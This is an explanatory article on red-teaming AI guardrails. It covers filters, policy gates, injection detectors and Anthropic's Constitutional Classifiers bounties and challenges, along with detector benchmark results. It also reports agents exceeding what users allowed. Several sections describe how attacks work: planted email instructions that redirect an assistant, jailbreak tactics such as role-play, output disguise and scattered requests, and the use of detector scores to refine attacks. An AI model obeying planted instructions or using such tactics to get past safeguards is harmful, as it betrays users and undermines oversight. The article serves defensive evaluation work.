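# Red-teaming AI guardrails before release, and how indirect prompt injection gets past them

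## What guardrails check and how they are tested before release

A guardrail is any check outside a language model's own training that can block, alter or flag an input, an output or an action. Developers add guardrails because training does not make a model refuse every harmful request or ignore every planted instruction, and because they can update a separate check faster than they can retrain the model. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its flaws. A red team attacks the guardrails and the model together, and the developer uses the results to decide whether to release the product.

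*guardscope* (2026), a study of runtime controls for AI agents (systems in which a language model works through a task in steps and calls tools such as a browser or a mail program), gives examples of several kinds of guardrail. NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit for writing sequences of checks around the model call. Llama Guard is a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. LlamaFirewall detects jailbreaks, compares the agent's behaviour with its stated goal, and scans the code the agent writes.

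### One request and four places for a check

An office manager might use an AI assistant that can read the manager's email, search the web and send messages. The manager asks it to find the email thread about next month's staff dinner, look up the restaurant's opening hours and confirm the booking. The assistant opens the thread, runs a search, reads the restaurant's page, writes a message, sends it and tells the manager that the job is done.

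A guardrail called an input filter can check the manager's typed dinner request before it reaches the model. The filter is typically a classifier that looks for forbidden requests. Llama Guard, for example, does this by sorting text into a fixed list of harm categories. The dinner request matches none of them, so it goes through.

Then the assistant fetches the emails and the web page. Other people wrote most of this text, and anyone who knows the manager's address can add more by sending an email. Input filters can also run here, between the tool that fetches the content and the model that reads it. Many are detectors, classifiers trained to recognise prompt injections. Products handle detected injections differently. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers around the Gemini assistant that remove emails or files containing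 malicious instructions and let Gemini answer from the rest, or block the response if every item is malicious. Claude Code, a programming agent, keeps the content but adds a warning. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a probe scans files, web pages and command output, and when it flags a suspected injection, the agent receives a warning to distrust the text and return to the user's request. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, adds the agent's stored memory to the inputs that need checking.

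To send the confirmation, the model has to issue a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, which here are the recipient, subject and body. A policy gate, which is a rule enforced in code, can allow or refuse this call regardless of the model's output. A gate for the office assistant might permit messages only to people already in the thread, or hold any message to a new address until the manager approves it. Gemini has a similar confirmation step before risky operations such as deleting a calendar event. A classifier can also check the call. Because the model writes the call as text, this is an output classifier, a guardrail that checks the model's output and can block it. In Claude Code, fixed rules allow operations that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and a classifier checks shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do damage.

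The reply to the manager is the last place for a check. An output classifier can scan it for harmful content, and simpler code can strip out dangerous elements. Google removes suspicious links from Gemini's answers and does not render images from external addresses, because attackers can use links and image addresses to carry private data out. Some designs concentrate their checking here to save time. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a safety framework for agents, checks the whole record of the task just before the reply goes out, because a long task may involve dozens or hundreds of tool calls and checking each one would add substantial overhead. If the office assistant has already emailed the wrong person, however, a check on the reply can report the mistake but cannot recall the email.

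### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input by which the user gets a model to break its developer's rules. For example, a user might wrap a request for dangerous chemistry in fiction until the model answers it. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the model reads while serving a user, who is often the one harmed. A stranger could send a manager an email with white text on a white background, telling the manager's AI assistant to forward all messages about salaries to an outside address. When the manager asks about dinner, the assistant reads the mailbox, and the stranger's text enters the model alongside the request. The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates the two attacks by what the attacker controls. A jailbreaker must be able to query the model, while an injector needs control over some resource that the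 system will later read, but no direct access to the application.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The team demonstrated its attacks on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and on applications of its own, and found that instructions on a web page could redirect a model that read the page, even when the instructions were invisible to visitors. It also warned that assistants that read and send email could be targets, and could spread worms that copy themselves from mailbox to mailbox. The team traced the weakness to a blurred line between data and instructions. NIST compares indirect prompt injection to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers learned to send commands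 and data to a database separately, but a language model still receives both in one stream.

A filter against jailbreaks may miss an injection if it checks only what the user types, because the injection can arrive in other text the model reads, such as an email from a stranger. Greshake and colleagues pointed out this gap in 2023, when some products did not apply their input filters to retrieved text.

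The same filter can still miss attacks when it is moved to the mailbox. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) observes that content moderators such as Llama Guard judge the safety of text in isolation, and a request to forward the salary emails contains nothing violent, sexual or illegal. The request is legitimate if the manager types it but an attack if a stranger does, so a filter cannot tell the two cases apart from the words alone. *AgentTrust* (2026) similarly objects that Llama Guard's verdict on a command that deletes every file depends on the surrounding text rather than on the fact that the deletion cannot be undone.

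Detectors built for injections have the opposite gap. They look for commands embedded in documents and are not designed to flag a user who leads the model towards forbidden material through a series of innocent-looking questions. Some vendors therefore keep the two checks separate. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Prompt Shields* describes one shield for user prompts and another for documents, and illustrates the second with an email assistant much like this one, except that it can read messages but not write them. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a guardrail system for agents, runs separate checks for injections in the user's turn, injections in tool results, and sensitive tool calls that the user's intent does not support.

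Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, since injected text can include a jailbreak to override the developer's instructions, as NIST notes. A jailbreak filter on incoming email will therefore probably stop some injections, but its score on jailbreaks can't be used to estimate how many. Detectors built to catch injections also miss some, as later incidents in Microsoft 365 Copilot and other products showed.

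### What the red team knows and can observe

A red team's results depend on what the developer tells it. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a briefing may cover what the model can do, which safeguards exist, how to use the test interface, which risks to prioritize and how to document a finding. Campaigns that look for unknown risks often give testers open-ended instructions, while more structured ones specify in advance which attacker to imitate and how to present results.

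Test results also depend on which version of the system testers receive. Testing a model without its safeguards shows what the bare model would do, but those findings may not hold for the product. Testers can attack the guardrails if they get the nearly finished system, although that version may still lack the enforcement and response measures that run in production.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of what an attacker can observe. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and internal states and can calculate how a small change to the input would change the output. With access to scores, the attacker can only send inputs but sees numerical outputs, such as the probability of each possible answer. At the most restricted level, the attacker sees only the final text or label. For a detector at the office assistant's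 mailbox, the attacker would have a copy of the detector at the first level, see its suspicion score for every test email at the second, and see only "blocked" or "not blocked" at the third.

Suppose an attacker rewords an email and sees the detector's suspicion score fall from 0.97 to 0.88. The detector still blocks the email, but the attacker now knows that the rewording helped and can build on it. If the detector returned only "blocked", the attacker wouldn't know this, and finding a wording that gets through would take longer.

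Feedback about the agent's behaviour also helps attackers. In a test reported in *CoER* (2026), a trained attacker model had up to three injections per case against Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. It succeeded in 38.75% of 1,187 cases when it could use its earlier attempts and the agent's reactions, and in 29.57% when it could not. *VeriGrey* (2026) compared a grey-box tester, which has a partial view of the agent's workings, with a black-box baseline. Without a defence, the grey-box tester reached the attacker's goal in 69.7% of cases and the baseline in 41.2%. With a detector on every tool result, the figures fell to 21.6% and 5.2%. Some of that gap may come from a better search method rather than the better view. Either way, a developer who ran only the black-box test on the defended agent would have found about a quarter of the success rate that the stronger tester achieved.

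How much access testers should have depends on who is likely to attack the product. A stranger who attacks the office assistant by email may not learn whether the detector stopped the message. But if the detector is a model anyone can download, the stranger can practise on a copy with full access. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources, a strict assumption that is usual in security research. They think a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors provides no true computational security.

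### Counting successes and false alarms

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. A scenario here is one task paired with one attacker's goal, such as the dinner request with the salary email waiting in the mailbox. The attempt budget, written k, is the number of tries the attacker gets at one scenario. If every try succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries would be

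1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% in one attempt, about 10% in ten and about 63% in a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and some scenarios never yield a successful attack, so the formula shows only how much per-attempt and per-scenario rates can differ. In a post on its browser extension Claude for Chrome, Anthropic reports the percentage of attacks that succeed when an automated attacker gets 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic adds that a 1% rate would still be a meaningful risk.

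*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) measured how the attacker's budget affects the success of attacks. The most robust model in its tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could send 150 queries and 66% at the maximum budget.

Testers also have to define a successful attack. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for detectors, counts an attack as successful when the detector labels it harmless and passes it on, whether or not the model behind it would obey. A test of the whole office assistant would count only the salary emails that were actually sent. That number can be much lower, because an injection that passes the detector can still fail at the model or the policy gate.

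The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that a guardrail wrongly flags. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through, and lowering one rate usually raises the other. For example, Anthropic tuned the quick first stage of Claude Code's action classifier to err towards blocking. That stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user allowed. A slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first one flags, cut the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the false-negative rate to 17%. Because 17% of 52 is only about nine actions, the true false-negative rate could be quite different. These 52 actions were also cases of an overeager agent, not of prompt injection.

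Small differences in the false-positive rate matter because attacks are rare. Suppose one email in 10,000 carries an injection, and a detector catches 90% of these with a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million emails, it would flag 90 injections and about 10,000 harmless emails, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on which harmless items the testers choose. Shire and Kim found that a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct) still flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. They deliberately picked difficult prompts, so the figure does not estimate the error rate on restaurant bookings, though it might be closer to the rate for an IT department's mailbox.

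### The stages of a release gate

A release gate is the point at which test results allow or block a move to production. The work before it varies by company but commonly starts with a written requirement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to translate a general policy into a statement of what the safeguards must prevent, ideally specifying the attackers they expect and the assumptions they are making, and then to list the safeguards they plan to use. The institute wrote this for misuse by users, but the method also applies to injections. For the office assistant, the requirement might be that no text in an email or web page can cause it to send a message to anyone the manager has not approved, even if a stranger gets 100 attempts. Writing the requirement down can expose gaps before anyone runs an attack. The team may find that nobody planned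 a check on calendar invitations, or that "approved" is not defined in the code.

The next step is fixed regression testing, which reruns known attacks after every change to the model, its instructions or a guardrail. It uses a static test set, a fixed list of attacks written without knowledge of the defence being tested. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes a catalogue of attacks collected from red teams, outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack and check it for duplicates, and software generates variants, some for training the defences and others held back for testing. Google then runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without a new defence to isolate the defence's effect. OpenAI likewise used red teamers' prompts as starting points for automated tests of its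 image generator DALL-E 3. These tests catch old weaknesses that have come back, but they are poor evidence of how a guardrail would perform against an attacker who changes method.

In an adaptive campaign, people and programs revise their attacks on a particular defence based on its responses. Programs can run more attacks and cover more unusual cases than manual testing could, but Anthropic reported that human security researchers consistently outperformed automated systems at finding creative attacks. Google also invites outside researchers to live events where they can attack features before release. A campaign can catch faults in how the parts of a defence work together, such as a detector that skips attachments combined with a policy gate that treats any address in an attachment as trusted. NIST cautions that evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or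 luck would find. Even if every attack in a campaign fails, others that were not tried could still succeed.

The team then runs harmless mail and requests through the guardrails and counts how many are wrongly blocked. The test should include harmless messages that look suspicious, such as newsletters full of commands to click and security bulletins that quote real attacks. Over-blocking can weaken security as well as annoy people. Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic describes an "approval fatigue" in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. To handle wrong blocks, Anthropic lets the agent look for a safer route and calls in the human only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total.

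A limited rollout exposes the assistant to real mailboxes, whose formats, languages and patterns of use no test set fully covers. Ahmad and colleagues note that only a deployed system fully shows how safe it is in production, but that developers get this information after users already have access. Starting with a small group limits the damage while the developer learns. Anthropic first released Claude for Chrome as a research preview, then opened it to all subscribers on one of its paid plans after improving the model and the safeguards.

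Before release, someone with the authority to block it compares the evidence with the requirement. The AI Security Institute recommends a written justification, open to outside review, that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* provides an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Comparing the documents can reveal a mismatch that no single test would. For example, the requirement may assume 100 attempts when the campaign allowed ten, or the developer may have replaced the model since the tests. Approval can also come with restrictions. The office assistant could be released without permission to send messages, so that it leaves them as drafts.

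After release, the operator can monitor logs for attempted and successful attacks. The AI Security Institute also wants a plan for regular reassessment because new jailbreaks keep appearing. How quickly the operator can respond depends on the guardrail. Gavish explains that Google can change the rules in its policy engine through a configuration update, whereas a machine-learning classifier needs new data and retraining. Monitoring works best on attacks that leave an unusual action in the log, such as a message to an unknown address. If a planted instruction only makes the assistant leave one email out of a summary, the log may contain nothing unusual, and the operator will depend on the manager to notice the omission.

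## Constitutional Classifiers: a misuse filter tested by paid attackers

Constitutional Classifiers are guardrails that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first built to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the first version. Anthropic has since redesigned the classifiers, extended the approach to cover hacking, and paid outsiders to attack several versions.

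The defence mainly targets the universal jailbreak, a single attack method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a set. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert making such a weapon would need accurate, detailed help at many separate steps, so an attack that unlocks one answer is much less useful than one that unlocks them all. Suppose a process has ten steps, and a jailbreak gets the detailed answer needed for each step 60% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The team used a somewhat more complex model of this kind, taking the 60% from its most successful attacker, and offered it only as an illustration. An attacker who can retry a failed step or look it up elsewhere would do better.

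### From a written list to two filters

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that describes permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as methods for purifying restricted chemicals. The rules on permitted content keep the classifiers from blocking too many harmless questions about the same subjects as the forbidden content.

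A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these examples, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and has a model write new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The company adds harmless material and fine-tunes language models on the whole set. Developers can cover a new threat by editing the list and generating new data.

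The first version used two classifiers. The input classifier checked the user's whole prompt for forbidden questions and for attempts to set up a code with the model, because a coded answer could look harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer. The output classifier checked the reply as the model wrote it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), it estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful, and it stopped the reply if the estimate crossed a threshold.

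Each reply in the training data has one label y, which is 1 if the whole reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. At token t the classifier predicts a probability p_t, and training penalises the gap between p_t and y at every token. Over the course of training, Anthropic gradually replaces p_t with the highest value so far:

m_t = max(p_1, …, p_t)

This matches how the classifier works in use, where a single high score ends the reply whatever the later scores would have been. The system cannot take back text the user has already seen, so a classifier that detects harm late may let through the part that is useful to an attacker.

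### A bounty on a prototype

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, on the platform HackerOne. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, including academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants received ten forbidden questions and a description of the system's architecture. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all ten, with smaller payments for fewer answers.

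An automated grader compared each answer with answers from a model without safeguards, and passed it if it scored at least half their average. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the team required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. Only four reports passed on the hardest question, while more than 30 passed on the easiest, so a different choice of ten questions could have changed the result.

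The team estimated the number of hours by counting the blocks of time in which each participant used the system and calibrating the total against a survey. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is near the low end. However, the team warns that people may have overstated their hours in the survey.

Many of the most successful reports relied on exploiting the grader. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others drew out very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms. The team believes that many of these answers would have been much less useful to a weapon maker than their scores suggest. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it worked because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output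 classifier had flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues did not count it, because the classifier itself had worked. An attacker would still have received the text, which is a good reason to test the classifiers and the surrounding software together.

The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusing that much makes a filter much harder for attackers to get past.

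### A usable version and a public challenge

For a deployable version, Anthropic expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model for the classifiers. It tested this version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

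These figures and the bounty results each apply only to the version tested. The usable version had a different constitution from the prototype, and the bounty participants had never attacked it. The definition of success also changed, so that in the automated test an answer could count as a successful attack if it covered a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer, including at least two distinct harmful ones. In early 2025, Anthropic had therefore tested its usable version mostly with prepared prompts, and the prototype that had withstood human attackers was impractical.

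Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from February 3 to 10, 2025. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons in order, one per level. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who had more than 300,000 chat interactions and spent about 3,700 hours. Two days in, it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

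Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants or teams did so in the last two days, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. It judged one of the four methods universal. It judged another borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer and adapt the method for some other questions. The other two winners also got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. The successful approaches included disguising the output, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

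Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real weapon maker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in production it could investigate users who kept triggering them and patch the weakness, provided it noticed the attack in time.

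### The 2026 redesign

Further tests exposed two general weaknesses in the first design, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Attackers can scatter a forbidden request through harmless-looking material for the model to reassemble, or they can make the model disguise its answer so that it looks innocent when read without the question. Both attacks exploit the separation between the input filter and the output classifier.

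Such tricks can make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. This loss helps the defender somewhat, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that others could preserve more of the model's ability.

The team's main remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It was more robust but required 50% more computation, so the team put a lighter classifier in front of it to decide which exchanges needed the fuller check. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. According to Anthropic, the system adds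 roughly 1% to the computation required.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs with paid human attackers and eight target questions. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight | Production traffic refused |
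|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. Its refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes this rate as an 87% drop from the original system, which is correct if the baseline is the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Compared with the first-generation system in the table, the drop is just under a third.

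One vulnerability is weak evidence for ranking the final design above the others. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and if these arose independently, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rules before testing the last two designs. It raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the questions, and gave participants sample questions with grading rubrics. It cut the reward for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting some that would have counted as high-risk.

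### Claude Fable 5 and the disputed jailbreak

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but different safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

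After a false alarm on Fable 5, the user therefore usually gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless. In early data, more than 95% of sessions never switched to the older model.

Before launch, an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Anthropic reported this result in its account of the cybersecurity classifiers, so it is weak evidence about the biology filters. Other outside red teams also found no universal jailbreak on long agentic tasks, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

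Shortly after the release, an attacker known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the attacker published screenshots and described using several AI agents to extract information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that the attacker had bypassed the model's own conversational refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers. It also said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the published outputs and that the rest contained only general, public information.

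Anthropic's distinction is valid, since getting a model to keep answering does not switch off a classifier outside it. But the classifiers are supposed to stop dangerous content, so whether they failed depends on how useful the answers were, and Anthropic judged that itself. It also reported that a wider review of recent usage found no successful circumvention, but outsiders cannot repeat that review without Anthropic's logs.

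A narrower bypass had much larger consequences. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Poireault (2026) attributes the controls to this technique in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

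Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The bounty had looked for universal jailbreaks and found none, but a lesser attack still took the product offline for more than two weeks.

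### What hours without a universal jailbreak can show

If attackers found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in N hours would be

e^(−rN)

This probability falls to 5% when rN is about 3, so N hours without a success rule out only rates above 3/N at 95% confidence. The 1,000 hours on Fable 5 rule out only rates above one universal jailbreak per 333 hours. The 2025 public challenge drew about eleven times those 333 hours of effort in a week.

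The rate is unlikely to be constant, since attackers learn as they go. If Anthropic had closed the public challenge after five days, it could have reported thousands of attempts and no universal jailbreak, but attackers found one within the next two days.

The number of universal jailbreaks also depends on the success criterion. The public challenge produced one under the contest's definition, two if the borderline case is included, and four if everyone who got detailed answers to all eight questions is counted. For Fable 5, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or harness that lets a user interact with a model as if its safeguards were absent, which is a different test from getting sufficiently detailed answers to a fixed list of questions.

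Anthropic has since moved towards measuring severity. Its draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others can obtain it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, the top level of that scale, and describes jailbreaking the safeguards as extremely difficult, "though not impossible". This does not rule out a universal jailbreak, because one that took months of specialist work to discover and great skill to use might rate below critical.

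Pay affects who takes part and how long they persist. The first bounty paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, and most of those hours went unpaid. An attacker who expects to profit from a cyberattack may have a much stronger incentive. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* later offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The standing programme now pays up to $35,000. Higher rewards make a null result more convincing if they attract people with the right skills.

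Attackers' skill can matter more than the hours they spend. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak in the two-stage design of 2026, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that automated search had defeated classifiers that human testers had failed to break. Its researchers advised developers to monitor for attacks across many queries instead of relying on checking each query separately. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect such attacks.

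Under the terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the standing bounty covers biological questions and pays, at Anthropic's sole discretion, only for universal jailbreaks that reveal substantial harmful information. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and need Anthropic's consent to publish a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. This secrecy keeps working attacks away from people who would use them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how Anthropic classified the reports it received.

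A bounty tests the classifiers only where they are running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that these classifiers had been off for contractors' exchanges with Anthropic's models over 11 months. Red-teaming the guarded product would not have revealed that gap. Finding it required listing every route to the model and checking that the filter was active on each.

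All of these bounties tested misuse by users, not indirect prompt injection. Anthropic reports results for indirect prompt injection separately in its system cards. The classifiers screen for dangerous subjects, so they would probably let through a planted request to forward salary emails.

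## Prompt-injection detectors scored on labelled test sets

Developers often choose a prompt-injection detector by its score on a labelled test set, which contains texts already marked as harmless or injected. Several studies have retested released detectors under stricter conditions and found that the published scores did not reliably predict how the detectors behave inside an agent.

### From training text to a block

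Most detectors are small. Meta's Prompt Guard, Protect AI's detector and PIGuard all build on versions of DeBERTa, a language model suited to classifying text rather than writing it. Developers fine-tune the model on labelled examples of harmless texts and known injections so that it learns to predict the label. Meta and Protect AI have not published their training data, but Li and Liu (2024) describe in *InjecGuard* how they built the detector now called PIGuard. They combined 20 public datasets and added machine-written examples in formats that those datasets covered poorly, such as spreadsheets and log files, for a total of 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. In their test, the detector took about 15 milliseconds per text and GPT-4o took almost eight seconds.

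The detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the application compares that score with a threshold, usually 0.5 by default. If the score is above the threshold, the application drops the text or stops the task and asks a person. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. A threshold together with its two error rates is called an operating point.

Long documents complicate this because these detectors read at most 512 tokens at once. Prompt Guard's instructions are to split longer documents into segments. The highest segment score then usually determines whether the whole document is flagged, so each extra segment adds a chance of a false alarm. If a developer instead cuts the document off at the limit, the rest goes unchecked.

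### How a benchmark score flatters a detector

Tuning the threshold separately for each dataset can inflate a detector's score. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that the best threshold for a single detector ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another. A deployed detector can't be retuned for each document, because nobody knows in advance which dataset an incoming email will resemble. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, tested their detector on 125 samples from BIPIA, a benchmark that plants instructions in emails, tables and code. Its F1 score was 80.2% at the threshold they used everywhere, and rose to 91.9% when they reset the threshold on those samples to match a competitor's false-positive rate.

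Many published results also omit the false-positive rate. Goehausen and Sousa, who evaluate their own company's detector, Gate, found that competitors reported it less often than any other metric. Without it, a high detection rate means little, since a detector that flags everything catches every attack. F1 penalises false alarms, but only weakly when most of the test items are attacks. About 73% of the 12,111 samples in the *Gate AI* study were attacks, so a detector that flagged every sample would have had an F1 of 84.4%.

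To avoid both problems, Goehausen and Sousa applied one threshold to all 16 of their public benchmarks, chosen to keep the overall false-positive rate at or below 1%. Gate then caught 95.4% of attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 98.9%, but its false-positive rate was 4.2%. To compare Gate with other detectors, they adjusted its threshold on each dataset to match the other detector's published false-positive rate. On a dataset from the company deepset, at a false-positive rate of 0.7%, Gate had an F1 of 88.7% and Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, had 82.3%. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that choosing the threshold on the samples being scored slightly inflates Gate's results. A bigger problem is that Gate was trained on other samples from the same 16 benchmarks, and Lakera Guard may not have been.

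Fomin measured how much a detector's score drops when it is tested on datasets it wasn't trained on. He trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples. In the usual test, on unseen samples from the training datasets, the classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. Fomin then trained the classifier on all the datasets except one, tested it on the missing one, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For classifiers built on three other models, the AUC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165.

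On harmless messages from the Enron email corpus, the classifier was 99.2% accurate when it had trained on other Enron messages and 82.6% accurate when it had not, though the two tests used different samples. At 82.6% accuracy, it falsely flagged about one email in six.

The gap probably arises because the classifier learns to recognise datasets. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so identifying the source was enough to get the label right, and a separate classifier could identify the source 96.6% of the time. But removing the features that depended most on particular datasets barely changed the results, and Fomin does not claim that these features caused the gap. Seven standard remedies did not close it.

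### Fifteen released detectors on an agent's own inputs

Fomin's main classifiers were experimental, whereas Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 publicly available detectors on the text they would screen in an agent. Liu took two benchmarks of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo (office work, travel, banking and chat) and τ-bench (customer service), and replayed the correct tool calls without a language model. This first run contained no attacks, so its outputs were harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, replayed the same calls and labelled every output that had changed as injected.

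The table's first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold on AgentDojo. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of its harmless outputs. The last three columns give the share of attacks caught when the threshold allows 1% false positives on that benchmark.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
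|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
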